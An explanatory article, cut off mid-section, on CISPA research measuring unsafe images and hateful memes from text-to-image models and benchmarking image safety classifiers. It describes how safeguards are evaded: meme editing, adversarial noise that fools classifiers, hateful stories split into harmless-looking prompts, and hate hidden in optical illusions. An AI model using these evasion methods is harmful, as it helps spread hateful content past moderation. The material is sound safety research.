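# CISPA research on unsafe AI-generated images and the misuse of generative AI

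## The research group and what it counts as an unsafe image

Text-to-image models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. They reached a wide audience in 2022, mainly through Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run without restriction. Most people made harmless pictures with it, but some made pornography, gore and racist caricatures. One online community devoted to sexual images from Stable Diffusion soon had more than 46,000 members. A research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, measures how much harmful material these models produce, how people misuse them and how well filters catch the results. The group's best-known paper, *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), examines unsafe images and hateful memes from Stable Diffusion and three similar models.

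Yang Zhang leads the group. According to CISPA's profile page *Yang Zhang*, he took his doctorate in Luxembourg, came to CISPA as a postdoc in 2017 and has been on its faculty since 2020. His main field is trustworthy machine learning (the privacy, safety and security of models), and he also studies misinformation and hateful memes. Yiting Qu, the first author of the image studies, did them as a doctoral student under Zhang and Michael Backes, and stayed on as a postdoc in November 2025. According to her dissertation, *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content* (2024), Zhang had the idea for *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu ran the experiments, and Qu, Xinyue Shen and Xinlei He labelled the classifier's training images by hand. Savvas Zannettou of TU Delft in the Netherlands, who had previously studied memes on fringe websites, co-authored all the group's image studies in this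 section.

### How the models work and how classifiers are scored

Most of the models in question work by diffusion. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second network starts from random noise, estimates which part of its input is noise, and the program subtracts a little of that estimate. After about 50 rounds an image remains. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.)

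The prompt steers every round. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, an earlier study of inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion, give the rule. The network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + *s* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number *s*, usually no higher than 20, sets how closely the image follows the text. The procedure does not distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. The network's training images largely determine what it can generate. Stable Diffusion's developers used billions of captioned images from the web, including some that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate.

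Nobody can check millions of outputs by eye, so researchers use an image safety classifier, a program that labels each picture safe or unsafe. Suppose 1,000 images include 100 unsafe ones, and a classifier flags 120 images, 80 of them correctly. Then:

- precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, is 80 out of 120, or 67%;
- recall, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%;
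- the false-positive rate, the share of safe images that it wrongly flags, is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%.

Counting every flagged image as unsafe would give an unsafe rate of 12%, when the true rate is 10%. The error gets much worse when unsafe images are rare. If only 10 of the thousand images were unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8 correct flags and 44 false alarms, so the reported rate would be 5.2% when the true rate is 1%.

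All of these scores presuppose a correct answer, and for a word like "unsafe" the answer has to come from people. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several annotators agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

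### The meme study that came first

The group's work on generated images grew out of research on memes from 4chan, an anonymous image board known for racist material. Zannettou had already counted memes on 4chan and other sites with another team. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) found that the cartoon character Pepe the Frog and its variants were among the most popular memes on every platform they studied. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism, treats Pepe as a hate symbol. The Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, made up 3.8% of meme posts on 4chan's politics board, /pol/.

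People often alter hateful memes, for example by giving the Happy Merchant caricature a sombrero or a politician's hair. The new version attacks a new target and may get past a filter that detects only the original. In *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) traced such variants with CLIP, an OpenAI model that assigns images and words positions in a shared space, with related ones close together. They found that if one starts at the Happy Merchant's position and moves in the direction of another image or a country's name, the nearby images tend to be memes that combine the two.

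The group ran the method on a dataset from 4chan and found about 3,300 variants of the Happy Merchant, some linked to particular countries, people or organisations. They intended the method to help human moderators, who would check each flagged variant. The group also obtained 150 real variants (73 of the Happy Merchant and 77 of Pepe), each paired with its target, and later compared AI-generated memes with them.

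### Five categories, built up from generated images

A meme study can start from a known symbol, but to measure everything harmful that an image generator might draw, the group first had to decide what counts as harmful. Qu told Koltermann (2023), for the CISPA website article *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images*, that researchers had no shared definition. The group took what Qu called a "data-driven" approach, generating thousands of suspect pictures and then seeing what kinds turned up.

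Qu and colleagues wanted prompts in the words of real people. They took 13 million /pol/ posts from mid-2016 to mid-2017 and kept the 59,409 sentences with the grammar of an ordinary picture caption. They then narrowed these to the 2,470 that Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated as severely toxic. They got another 1,577 prompts by searching Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 34 keywords from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. They ran each of the 4,047 prompts through Stable Diffusion three times, with the built-in safety filter removed, and got 12,141 images.

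Q16, a detector that other researchers had built on CLIP to tell morally negative pictures from positive ones, flagged 4,840 of the images, about 40%. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 16 groups of similar pictures. Two authors took the ten images nearest the centre of each group, 160 in all, and described each one independently. They agreed on a codebook, recoded all the images and merged the codes into themes. Five themes were unsafe: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. An image counts as unsafe if it fits at least one of these five.

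The sixth and largest theme contained nothing unsafe. It covered 68 of the 160 images (43%), mostly pictures of illegible text, along with comics, ruins and garbage. The coders saw only the most typical members of each cluster, so this share is not a reliable estimate of Q16's precision, but it is consistent with other evidence. Schramowski and colleagues had noticed that Q16 flags harmless pictures. Qu and colleagues, who labelled 800 images by hand and set aside 40% of them for testing classifiers, measured its precision at 0.49. The 40% of images that Q16 flagged therefore does not reliably show how many were really unsafe.

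The procedure is also less open-ended than "data-driven" suggests, because the Lexica keywords came from OpenAI's policy and harm that Q16 missed could not form a cluster. Self-harm is not among the five themes, although OpenAI's policy lists it and Schramowski and colleagues had included it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and call for a more comprehensive definition.

### Eleven categories, taken from a company's rules

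A year later, the group adopted all 11 categories of OpenAI's DALL·E content policy, as it stood in April 2022, for *UnsafeBench*, a benchmark of image safety classifiers (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). They chose this list because ideas of what is unsafe vary with cultural background and many other studies already used it. For example, Schramowski and colleagues had based their seven categories on a general definition of offensive data that they saw reflected in the same policy.

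| Category | Schramowski and colleagues | Qu and colleagues, 2023 | Qu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | yes | yes | yes |
| Violence | yes | yes | yes |
| Sexual | yes | yes | yes |
| Shocking or disturbing | yes | yes | yes |
| Harassment | yes | no | yes |
| Self-harm | yes | no | yes |
| Illegal activity | yes | no | yes |
| Political | no | yes | yes |
| Deception | no | no | yes |
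| Public and personal health | no | no | yes |
| Spam | no | no | yes |

The political category is hard to defend as a kind of harm. It covers politicians, ballot boxes, protests and anything else that someone might use to influence a campaign, so a drawing of a peaceful march counts as "unsafe". A company may have good reasons to keep such pictures off its service even if they hurt no one. Schramowski and colleagues left politics out and kept to "tangible acts of inappropriate behavior". Politics may be among the five themes of 2023 partly because the /pol/ posts span a US presidential election. Including it affects the results, since political images were the largest of the five categories for Stable Diffusion.

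Much the same is true of health, spam and deception. The health category includes the treatment and prevention of disease, and deception covers major conspiracies or events related to ongoing geopolitical events. Together with politics, these categories account for 1,363 of the 4,048 images that the 2024 annotators labelled unsafe, or about a third, compared with 160 for hate. The longer list's explicit definitions and the category label on each unsafe image are points in its favour, because a reader who rejects the political category can exclude it and recalculate.

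### How far the annotators agreed

When the two authors coded themes in 2023, they reached a good kappa of 0.74. Three authors then labelled 800 single images for a classifier, and kappa fell to 0.49. For *UnsafeBench*, three authors labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or not applicable (blurry pictures, for instance), and kappa was 0.47. These verbal ratings are applied loosely, since the 2023 paper describes its 0.49 as "fair" and the 2024 paper describes its 0.47 as "moderate".

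The higher score came from an easier task. The theme coders worked on typical images, using a codebook they had just agreed on after discussing a first round, while the later annotators had to judge every image they were given, including borderline cases. If each annotator used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final dataset, they would agree on 37% of images by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 would mean they agreed on roughly two images in three.

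In 2024, two authors labelled each image and a third broke the tie where they disagreed, so for many images one of the three annotators disagreed with the label counted as correct. Precision and recall are measured against these labels. When a classifier is marked wrong on a borderline image, its answer may match the outvoted annotator's.

These annotators were also colleagues who had helped design the study and read the same definitions. A more varied group might well have agreed less. Qu and colleagues concede that manual annotation may introduce bias, and in 2024 they list the small number of annotators as a limitation. They say they did not hire crowdworkers because untrained workers may lack the expertise to recognise, for example, a neo-Nazi symbol in a tattoo, and because they did not want to expose outsiders to thousands of disturbing pictures.

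The 2023 study used public, anonymous data, and the group reports that its institutional review boards did not consider it human subjects research. The 2024 benchmark went through an ethics review. The board approved the annotation on the condition that annotators saw nothing illegal to view or own, such as child sexual abuse material, and the group states that the dataset contains none. The group shares the labelled images only on request and only for research, so outsiders have to request an image before they can check its label.

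## Measuring how often image generators produce unsafe images and hateful memes

After defining their five categories, Qu and colleagues tested four text-to-image models that anyone could download: Stable Diffusion 1.4, its close relative Latent Diffusion, and two independent imitations of OpenAI's DALL·E models, called DALL·E 2-demo and DALL·E mini. They gave each model the same 1,434 prompts and generated three images per prompt, for a total of 17,208 images.

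The prompts came in four sets:

- 500 toxic sentences from 4chan. The group kept the ones that best matched the pictures Stable Diffusion had made from them.
- 404 prompts from the Lexica gallery, which the group found by searching for 66 keywords related to the five categories.
- 30 template prompts, which the researchers wrote themselves by inserting explicitly unsafe phrases into one fixed sentence.
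- 500 harmless captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

The first three sets represent a worst case, in which someone is trying to get unsafe images. The captions serve as a baseline.

### The classifier behind the counts

The group built its own classifier on top of CLIP to label so many images. The classifier passes CLIP's output for each image to five small neural networks, one per unsafe category, and labels the image unsafe if any of them returns a yes.

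The group trained these networks on 60% of its 800 hand-labelled images and tested them on the other 40%. Precision was 0.87 and recall 0.78. With those scores, a classifier flags about 90 images for every 100 that are unsafe, so it should slightly undercount them on similar images. The rarer categories had very little training data. Only 35 of the 800 images were hateful, which leaves about 21 for training.

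The classifier did worse in two later tests by the same research group. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, a comparison of three Stable Diffusion versions, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried it on 1,992 hand-labelled images. It was right on 74.3%, compared with 90% in the original test. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter scored 80.2%. Both scores are below the 85% that a program would have got by calling every image safe, because 1,697 of the images were safe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a study of newer models, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that the classifier agreed with human annotators on 73.5% of 400 images. The 2023 counts come from the kind of images that the classifier had trained on, so they are probably more accurate than these retests suggest, but the retests are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

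### How the choice of prompts shapes the rate

The classifier labelled 14.56% of the 17,208 images unsafe. The table gives the unsafe rate for each model and prompt set, in percent.

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2-demo | DALL·E mini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 18.13 | 22.00 | 7.67 | 15.53 | 15.83 |
| Lexica | 39.27 | 24.75 | 13.61 | 33.25 | 27.72 |
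| Template | 68.89 | 30.00 | 26.67 | 76.67 | 50.56 |
| Harmless captions | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Overall | 18.92 | 15.53 | 7.16 | 16.64 | 14.56 |

The overall rate depends heavily on how many prompts of each kind the researchers used. The following calculations are based on the rates in the table and are not in the paper. The harmless captions produced 6,000 of the 17,208 images, but only 30 of the about 2,506 unsafe ones. Without the captions, the rate is 22.1% (2,476 of 11,208 images). If the three harmful sets count equally, so that the 30 template prompts weigh as much as the 500 from 4chan, the rate is 31.4%.

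These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe picture, since that depends on what people type. Qu's (2023) plain-language summary, *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models*, describes 14.56% as the models' average probability of generating unsafe images, but that is true only for this mix of prompts. The summary also gives separate rates of 15.83% to 50.56% for the harmful sets and 0.5% for the harmless one, which are much more useful.

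The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Stable Diffusion has the highest overall rate of unsafe images, but it ranks highest on only one prompt set, Lexica. Lexica is a gallery of Stable Diffusion images, so people wrote its prompts for that model. The group also chose the 4chan prompts based on how well Stable Diffusion had illustrated them. Both choices may have raised its rate relative to the other models. When the three harmful prompt sets are weighted equally, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E mini have nearly the same rate, 42.1% and 41.8%.

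The Lexica prompts produced unsafe images far more often than the 4chan prompts, a difference that does not depend on the mix of prompts. Yet all of the 4chan prompts were toxic according to Google's Perspective API, compared with 1% of the Lexica prompts, so how offensive a prompt sounds is a poor guide to whether the image will be unsafe.

The 0.5% figure for harmless captions is probably too high, because the group checked the 30 flagged images and found that only some were unsafe. One of the unsafe images was a sexually explicit picture that Stable Diffusion made from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's chest.

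### Are unsafe training images the root cause?

Qu and colleagues say the "root cause" of unsafe output is the large number of unsafe images in the training data, and Qu repeats this in her dissertation. To estimate that number, the group sampled 700,000 images from each model's training data and ran the classifier on them.

| Model | Training images flagged (%) | Flagged as political (%) | Generated images flagged (%) |
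|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5.29 | 3.99 | 18.92 |
| Latent Diffusion | 5.80 | 3.65 | 15.53 |
| DALL·E 2-demo | 5.66 | 3.58 | 7.16 |
| DALL·E mini | 3.46 | 2.07 | 16.64 |

Most of the flagged training images are political, a category that includes any picture of a politician. Excluding that category lowers the estimates to between 1.3% and 2.3%.

Even those figures may consist largely of false alarms. The paper gives no false-positive rate, but its other results allow a rough estimate. If the 320 test images had the same share of unsafe images as the full 800, about 88 were unsafe and 232 safe. A recall of 0.78 means the classifier correctly flagged about 69 images, and a precision of 0.87 means it wrongly flagged about 10, or 4.4% of the safe images. At that rate, it would flag about 4.4% of a training set that contained no unsafe images.

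The true error rate on training images could be much lower, since the classifier flagged only 0.5% of the images made from harmless captions, and ordinary web photographs may be more like those. However, the classifier had learned only from AI-generated images, and the group does not report checking any of the flagged training images by hand, so it is unknown how many were really unsafe.

Qu and colleagues tested whether models trained on a larger share of unsafe images produce more unsafe output. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Across the four models, tau was −0.33, with two of the six possible pairs in the same order in both rankings and four in the opposite order. Four models are far too few to settle the question, since two unrelated rankings of four items would give a tau at least this far from zero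 three times out of four. The researchers accept that the training shares cannot explain why some models are riskier than others, but they still call the training data the root cause.

A controlled experiment provided better evidence three years later. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model from scratch several times, changing only the training images. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images. Unsafe images made up 16.6% of the output when the training data contained no flagged images, and 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were flagged. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate stayed at around 1% regardless of the training data.

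Unsafe training images make a model's output less safe, but they are not the main cause, since a model trained without them still produced unsafe images at more than 60% of the highest rate. Unsafe images missed in filtering were not the main reason either, because the rate was still 13.6% when Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that four separate classifiers all considered safe. They suspect that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. The training data had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, and they found no clear link for hate. That fits the 2023 data, in which DALL·E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images (0.06%) but the largest share of hateful output (2.72%).

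### Hateful memes

In a separate experiment on hateful memes, Qu and colleagues first used the names of 20 memes popular on /pol/ as prompts. DALL·E mini produced recognisable images of four, including Pepe the Frog, and the other three models produced none. Someone who wanted to make such memes with Stable Diffusion would therefore have to supply a picture of the meme.

The group tested this on two memes, Pepe and the Happy Merchant, using three general-purpose editing methods that alter existing pictures based on a text prompt. They wrote one prompt for each of the 150 real variants from their earlier meme study, describing how the variant depicts its target. Each method generated eight images per prompt for each meme, for a total of 2,400 images per method.

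Two authors then inspected a random sample of 100 images per method, half for each meme. An image counted as a success if it kept the features of the original meme and clearly showed the target. The annotators' kappa was 0.85, far above the 0.49 for labelling images as unsafe, probably because the criterion for success is much narrower.

The best method succeeded in 24 of 100 images, and the other two in 9 and 10. The paper gives no margins of error, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the best method's success rate is 17% to 33%. Its lead over the other two is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 9 and 10 could easily be. The best method also did better with the Happy Merchant (15 of 50) than with Pepe (9 of 50), though that gap could easily be chance too. The experiment covered only these two memes, so it provides little evidence about other hateful memes.

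The exact rate hardly matters to an abuser, though, who loses almost nothing by discarding failed images. Even at 17%, the best method's 2,400 images would include about 400 usable ones.

The group also claims that the generated memes are comparable in quality to the real variants, but the evidence for this is weaker because it rests on average similarity scores from CLIP. Resemblance to the original meme averaged 0.71 to 0.78 for the three methods and 0.79 for the real variants. The match with the text averaged 0.16 to 0.18 for the methods and 0.22 for the real variants. At least three-quarters of the inspected images from every method were failures, so these averages mainly describe failed memes. An image that barely changes the original meme can also score high on resemblance without attacking anyone new. The method with the highest resemblance score succeeded in only 10 of 100 images.

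The group's classifier flagged only 19 of the 43 successful memes (44%). The rates for hateful images in the main measurement, such as 1.79% for Stable Diffusion, may therefore be too low.

All this assumes that the user wants hateful or otherwise unsafe images. In other work that Leng and colleagues cite, the group found that a model tampered with during training can produce unsafe images even from harmless prompts.

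### Later models, and what a low rate can hide

The models tested in *Unsafe Diffusion* are now several generations old. Wu and colleagues tested later versions of Stable Diffusion with 1,334 prompts, most of them from that 2023 study. The share of unsafe images fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 (October 2022) to 14.4% in version 2.1 (December 2022) and 11.3% in Stable Diffusion XL (July 2023).

Wu and colleagues got these numbers from Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which mostly detects sexual content. When two of the researchers looked at the images themselves, they saw a decline only in sexual content, and the other four categories were about as bad as before. That decline makes sense for version 2.1, because its developers had filtered adult images out of the training data, but they have not disclosed how they trained XL.

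The decline did not last across the field either. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 openly available models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. They point out that a model that draws better will also draw unsafe things better, so the rise need not mean developers have become careless. When they gave the model with the lowest unsafe rate extra training on a small set of attractive and entirely safe pictures, its rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

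An image has to show something recognisable to count as unsafe, so a model that fails to draw what the prompt describes will get a low unsafe rate. There was already a hint of this in 2023, when DALL·E 2-demo had the lowest unsafe rate of the four models and its images also matched the harmful prompts least well.

Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models, both variants of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with five multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system and tend to follow complicated prompts better than diffusion models. They used 1,184 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, including the three harmful sets from 2023, and generated ten images per prompt with each model, for a total of 82,880. They labelled the images with OpenAI's Moderation API, which had agreed with human annotators on 89.2% of a test sample.

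The multimodal models generally produced unsafe images more often than the diffusion models. The gap was especially clear when the researchers rewrote the 30 template prompts as longer, more detailed sentences. On these prompts, the two diffusion models produced unsafe images 28.0% and 20.0% of the time, and the multimodal models between 30.0% and 61.3%.

Part of the explanation is that the diffusion models often failed to produce a proper picture. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts with complex wording from the 4chan set and counted damaged images, which were garbled or only displayed text. The diffusion models returned damaged images 80% and 66% of the time, while no multimodal model did so more than 4.5% of the time. The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged images safe. For example, if a model returns 80 damaged images out of 100, and 10 of the other 20 are unsafe, its unsafe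 rate is 10%, even though half of its intact pictures are unsafe.

When the researchers replaced the unsafe words in the prompts with harmless ones, the diffusion models' share of damaged images barely changed (75.5% and 66.5%), so the damage was not a response to offensive wording. With a Chinese translation of the long template prompts, both diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero because their images were damaged or unrelated to the text, while the multimodal models' rates went up to 24.3%.

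It is less clear how much of the overall gap this explains. The researchers counted damaged images only for 50 prompts they had picked for their complexity, not for the long English template prompts, where the gap was clear. It is also doubtful that the gap comes from the type of model. The two main diffusion models belong to one family, and a third, FLUX.1-schnell, reached 49.0% on the short template prompts, more than some of the multimodal models. When Leng and colleagues rescored the images with the 2023 classifier, the multimodal models were still worse overall, but two of the five scored below both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the short template prompts.

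The main comparison tested the models with all external safeguards switched off. In an appendix, Leng and colleagues added a filter that blocks sexual and similar images, and counted blocked images as safe. With the filter, the two diffusion models had unsafe-image rates of 19.0% and 15.0% on the long template prompts, while the multimodal models' rates ranged from 30.0% to 46.0%. Leng and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models remain consistently less safe even with the filter. However, on the short template prompts, the multimodal model Bagel scored 26.7%, slightly below the 27.7% of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

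The researchers also tested OpenAI's official DALL·E 2, which had an unsafe rate below 5% on both sets of template prompts. This rate is a poor measure of what the model itself can generate, because OpenAI's service rejects many such requests before generating anything.

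## Testing the filters meant to stop unsafe images

A developer can try to stop unsafe images by cleaning the training data, refusing certain prompts, or checking each finished image. Qu and colleagues discussed all three methods in their 2023 paper.

Cleaning the training data is the only one of the three measures that users can't switch off once they have downloaded the model. They can remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter, for example, as the group did for its own measurements. The group therefore recommended stricter filtering of datasets, though the later experiment by Friedrich and colleagues suggests that this helps only to a degree.

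Refusing prompts takes little computation and happens before any image exists. When the group dropped every prompt that contained one of 66 keywords, the unsafe rate fell from 14.56% to 9.34%. This was an easy test, because the group had used the same keywords to find its Lexica prompts. The second figure also covers only the remaining prompts, so even dropping harmful prompts at random would have lowered it by increasing the share of harmless captions. A keyword list also only works on an online service, because people who run an openly released model on their own computer can ignore it.

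Checking the finished image works even when the prompt sounds innocent, and social media platforms can also check images made elsewhere. But this requires a good classifier, and the group's own classifier flagged only 44.19% of the successful hateful memes.

### How UnsafeBench works

The group then tested other people's classifiers as well. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords covering OpenAI's 11 categories to search two collections: LAION-5B, which holds billions of images from the web, and the Lexica gallery. Of the 12,932 images they annotated, 5,815 came from the web and 7,117 from Lexica. They kept the 10,146 that were clear enough to judge. (The final version of the paper, from 2025, gives a kappa of 0.70 for the labels instead of 0.47.)

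The group deliberately took the safe images from the same searches as the unsafe ones, to test whether classifiers can tell harmful pictures from acceptable ones that look similar. Many of the safe images are therefore borderline cases, and false-positive rates on this dataset should be higher than on everyday photographs.

Five of the eight classifiers are conventional ones, small programs that only sort images:

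- Q16, the detector of morally negative images that the group had used in 2023
- the group's own classifier from 2023
- Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which compares each image with 20 sensitive concepts
- NSFW_Detector, which mainly detects sexual images
- NudeNet, which detects only sexual images

The other three, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the openly available LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. The researchers gave each model three different prompts about every image and used the majority answer. If a model refused to answer, they counted the image as flagged. The tests date from 2023–24, and all of these models are now several generations old.

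The group scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 0.73, but the score means little without a baseline. About 40% of the images in *UnsafeBench* are unsafe, so labeling every image unsafe would give a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.57. Across all categories, GPT-4V scored 0.71, while InstructBLIP (0.56) and LLaVA (0.55) scored slightly below that baseline. The two models are not really worse than a filter that blocks everything, since such a filter would be useless, but an F1 of 0.55 is too low to rely on.

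### Results by category

The table shows the average F1 for each category, calculated from the scores Qu and colleagues published. Each average includes only the classifiers designed to detect that kind of image.

| Category | Average F1 | Best F1 | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 0.77 | 0.84 | GPT-4V |
| Sexual | 0.76 | 0.85 | GPT-4V |
| Illegal activity | 0.64 | 0.78 | GPT-4V |
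| Violence | 0.60 | 0.74 | GPT-4V |
| Political | 0.56 | 0.78 | GPT-4V |
| Deception | 0.54 | 0.67 | GPT-4V |
| Health | 0.53 | 0.58 | LLaVA |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 0.59 | GPT-4V and LLaVA |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 0.68 | GPT-4V |
| Spam | 0.36 | 0.54 | GPT-4V |
| Hate | 0.35 | 0.53 | Q16 |

The paper gives averages close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images. For hate, harassment and self-harm, it gives "below 0.6" in the introduction and "below 0.5" in the results. The published scores support the lower figure.

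The hate category also shows how F1 scores can mislead. Q16 has the best score, but it missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4%. GPT-4V scored lower because it raised more false alarms, flagging 42.5% of the safe images in this category, against 16.6% for Q16. These figures imply that about 28% of the images GPT-4V flagged were actually hateful, compared with about 43% for Q16. A platform with human moderators to check every flag might still prefer GPT-4V. Both models missed some well-known symbols, including tattooed swastikas and the Happy Merchant.

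GPT-4V was also slow and expensive, taking about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. Its overall F1 score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the prompt. Many researchers instead used a cheap combination of Q16 and NudeNet, which scored 0.665 on the categories it covers.

### Why AI-generated images cause errors

Classifiers trained on photographs tended to do worse on AI-generated images. On sexual images, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.83 for real pictures to 0.73 for generated ones, NSFW_Detector's from 0.78 to 0.68, and NudeNet's from 0.65 to 0.60. But the group's 2023 classifier, trained only on generated images, did better on generated images than on real ones, as did LLaVA and InstructBLIP. GPT-4V's overall score hardly changed.

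The researchers sorted the misclassified images into clusters and found that many of the generated ones looked like paintings or drawings, and many were grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took 40 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and made painted and grid versions of each. They discarded every version whose content had changed, which left 17 photographs and 153 variations. The classifiers failed more often as the painted style became stronger and the grid finer.

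This is decent evidence that style and layout matter, but 17 photographs is a small sample. The researchers also chose pictures that the classifiers had gotten right, so altering them could only lower the score. Some of the errors may be disagreements about what is unsafe. The researchers counted a painted nude as equivalent to a photographed one, though they acknowledged that this is an open question.

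Deliberate tampering was a much bigger problem than style. The researchers added faint noise to images that the classifiers had judged correctly. Random noise made almost no difference. When they used a classifier's internals to calculate noise that would cause an error, the strongest method fooled each of the five conventional classifiers more than 99% of the time. LLaVA still judged 71% of the real and 59% of the generated images correctly under the same attack. The paper's averages for the conventional classifiers, 29% to 51%, look less alarming because they include the random noise. An attacker needs a copy of the classifier to calculate the noise, but all five are freely available.

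### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues used the group's labelled images to build a better filter, PerspectiveVision. They gave LLaVA extra training on 80% of *UnsafeBench* and kept the rest for testing. Users choose which of the 11 categories count as unsafe. To make the model follow that choice, they also trained it to answer "safe" when an unsafe image was paired with a list of categories that did not apply to it.

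They compared it with other filters on six datasets, including the held-out part of *UnsafeBench*.

| Filter | F1, all six datasets | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 0.836 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4V | 0.830 | 0.665 |
| Best combination of conventional classifiers | 0.823 | 0.680 |
| Microsoft's filter | 0.745 | 0.480 |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0.689 | 0.540 |

Overall, PerspectiveVision is barely ahead of GPT-4V. It has a clear lead on AI-generated images, but only two of the six datasets contain any. One is *UnsafeBench*, where the test images came from the same searches and annotators as the training images. On the other, the group's 800 images from 2023, PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 against GPT-4V's 0.577, which is a real improvement but still leaves many errors.

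The extra training helped more against tampering. PerspectiveVision correctly classified an average of 95% of the altered *UnsafeBench* images across the same four kinds of noise, compared with 67% to 73% for LLaVA without the training. PerspectiveVision is free to use. Other researchers used *UnsafeBench* as one of the tests in *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a newer image filter.

All these filters look for something visible in a single picture. In *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), the group tested six moderation classifiers on 1,571 AI-generated optical illusions that hid hateful messages. One classifier's accuracy fell to 20.9% for hidden hate speech and 24.5% for hidden symbols, and the others detected almost nothing.

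### Hateful stories made of harmless images

A hateful visual story is an ordered set of images that are each harmless alone but together convey something hateful. Nazi picture books for children used this technique in the 1930s. Newer image generators make such stories easy to create because they use the earlier conversation as context and can keep the same characters from one picture to the next.

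In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial generators would produce such stories. They collected 4,151 posts from 4chan's /pol/ board over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators picked out 64 that told a story against a group of people, and the team excluded nine that involved the sexual exploitation of children. Fifty of the remaining 55 attacked a social group, most often Black people, East Asians or Jews, and the other five were dark distortions of children's stories.

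The researchers rewrote each story as two to five prompts, each describing an ordinary scene. They prepared every story in English and Chinese and in three visual styles (one photorealistic and two cartoon), then ran each version three times on five generators from Google and OpenAI, for a total of 4,950 sessions. If a generator refused a prompt, they sent it once more. The generators completed 4,717 sessions. Two annotators judged whether each finished story was hateful. They agreed on 95.2% of the stories, and a third annotator decided the rest.

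| Generator | Failed sessions (%) | Hateful, all completed stories (%) | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2 | 80.4 | 96.9 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1 | 82.9 | 99.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |

Even if every failed session counts as a success for the safety filters, the generators produced the hateful story in 79% to 94% of attempts.

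Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 look safer than the other generators only in Chinese. Some stories depend on words in the picture, for example on a sign or in a speech bubble. Both generators interpreted the Chinese prompts correctly but often drew garbled characters, so the hateful message was lost and the annotators labelled the story safe. In English, where the lettering was legible, both were as unsafe as the others. Damaged images from diffusion models also lowered the unsafe rates in the group's other 2026 study.

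The high rates are not very surprising, since the hateful meaning was already in the sequence of prompts and a generator only had to follow them. The experiment shows that the safeguards on these services almost never reacted, but it does not measure how many people make such stories.

### Can filters detect the stories?

Leng and colleagues tested detectors on 969 hateful stories from the three generators that could write Chinese properly. They also made 990 harmless stories by changing each script as little as possible, keeping the same kinds of people and places but removing the hateful meaning.

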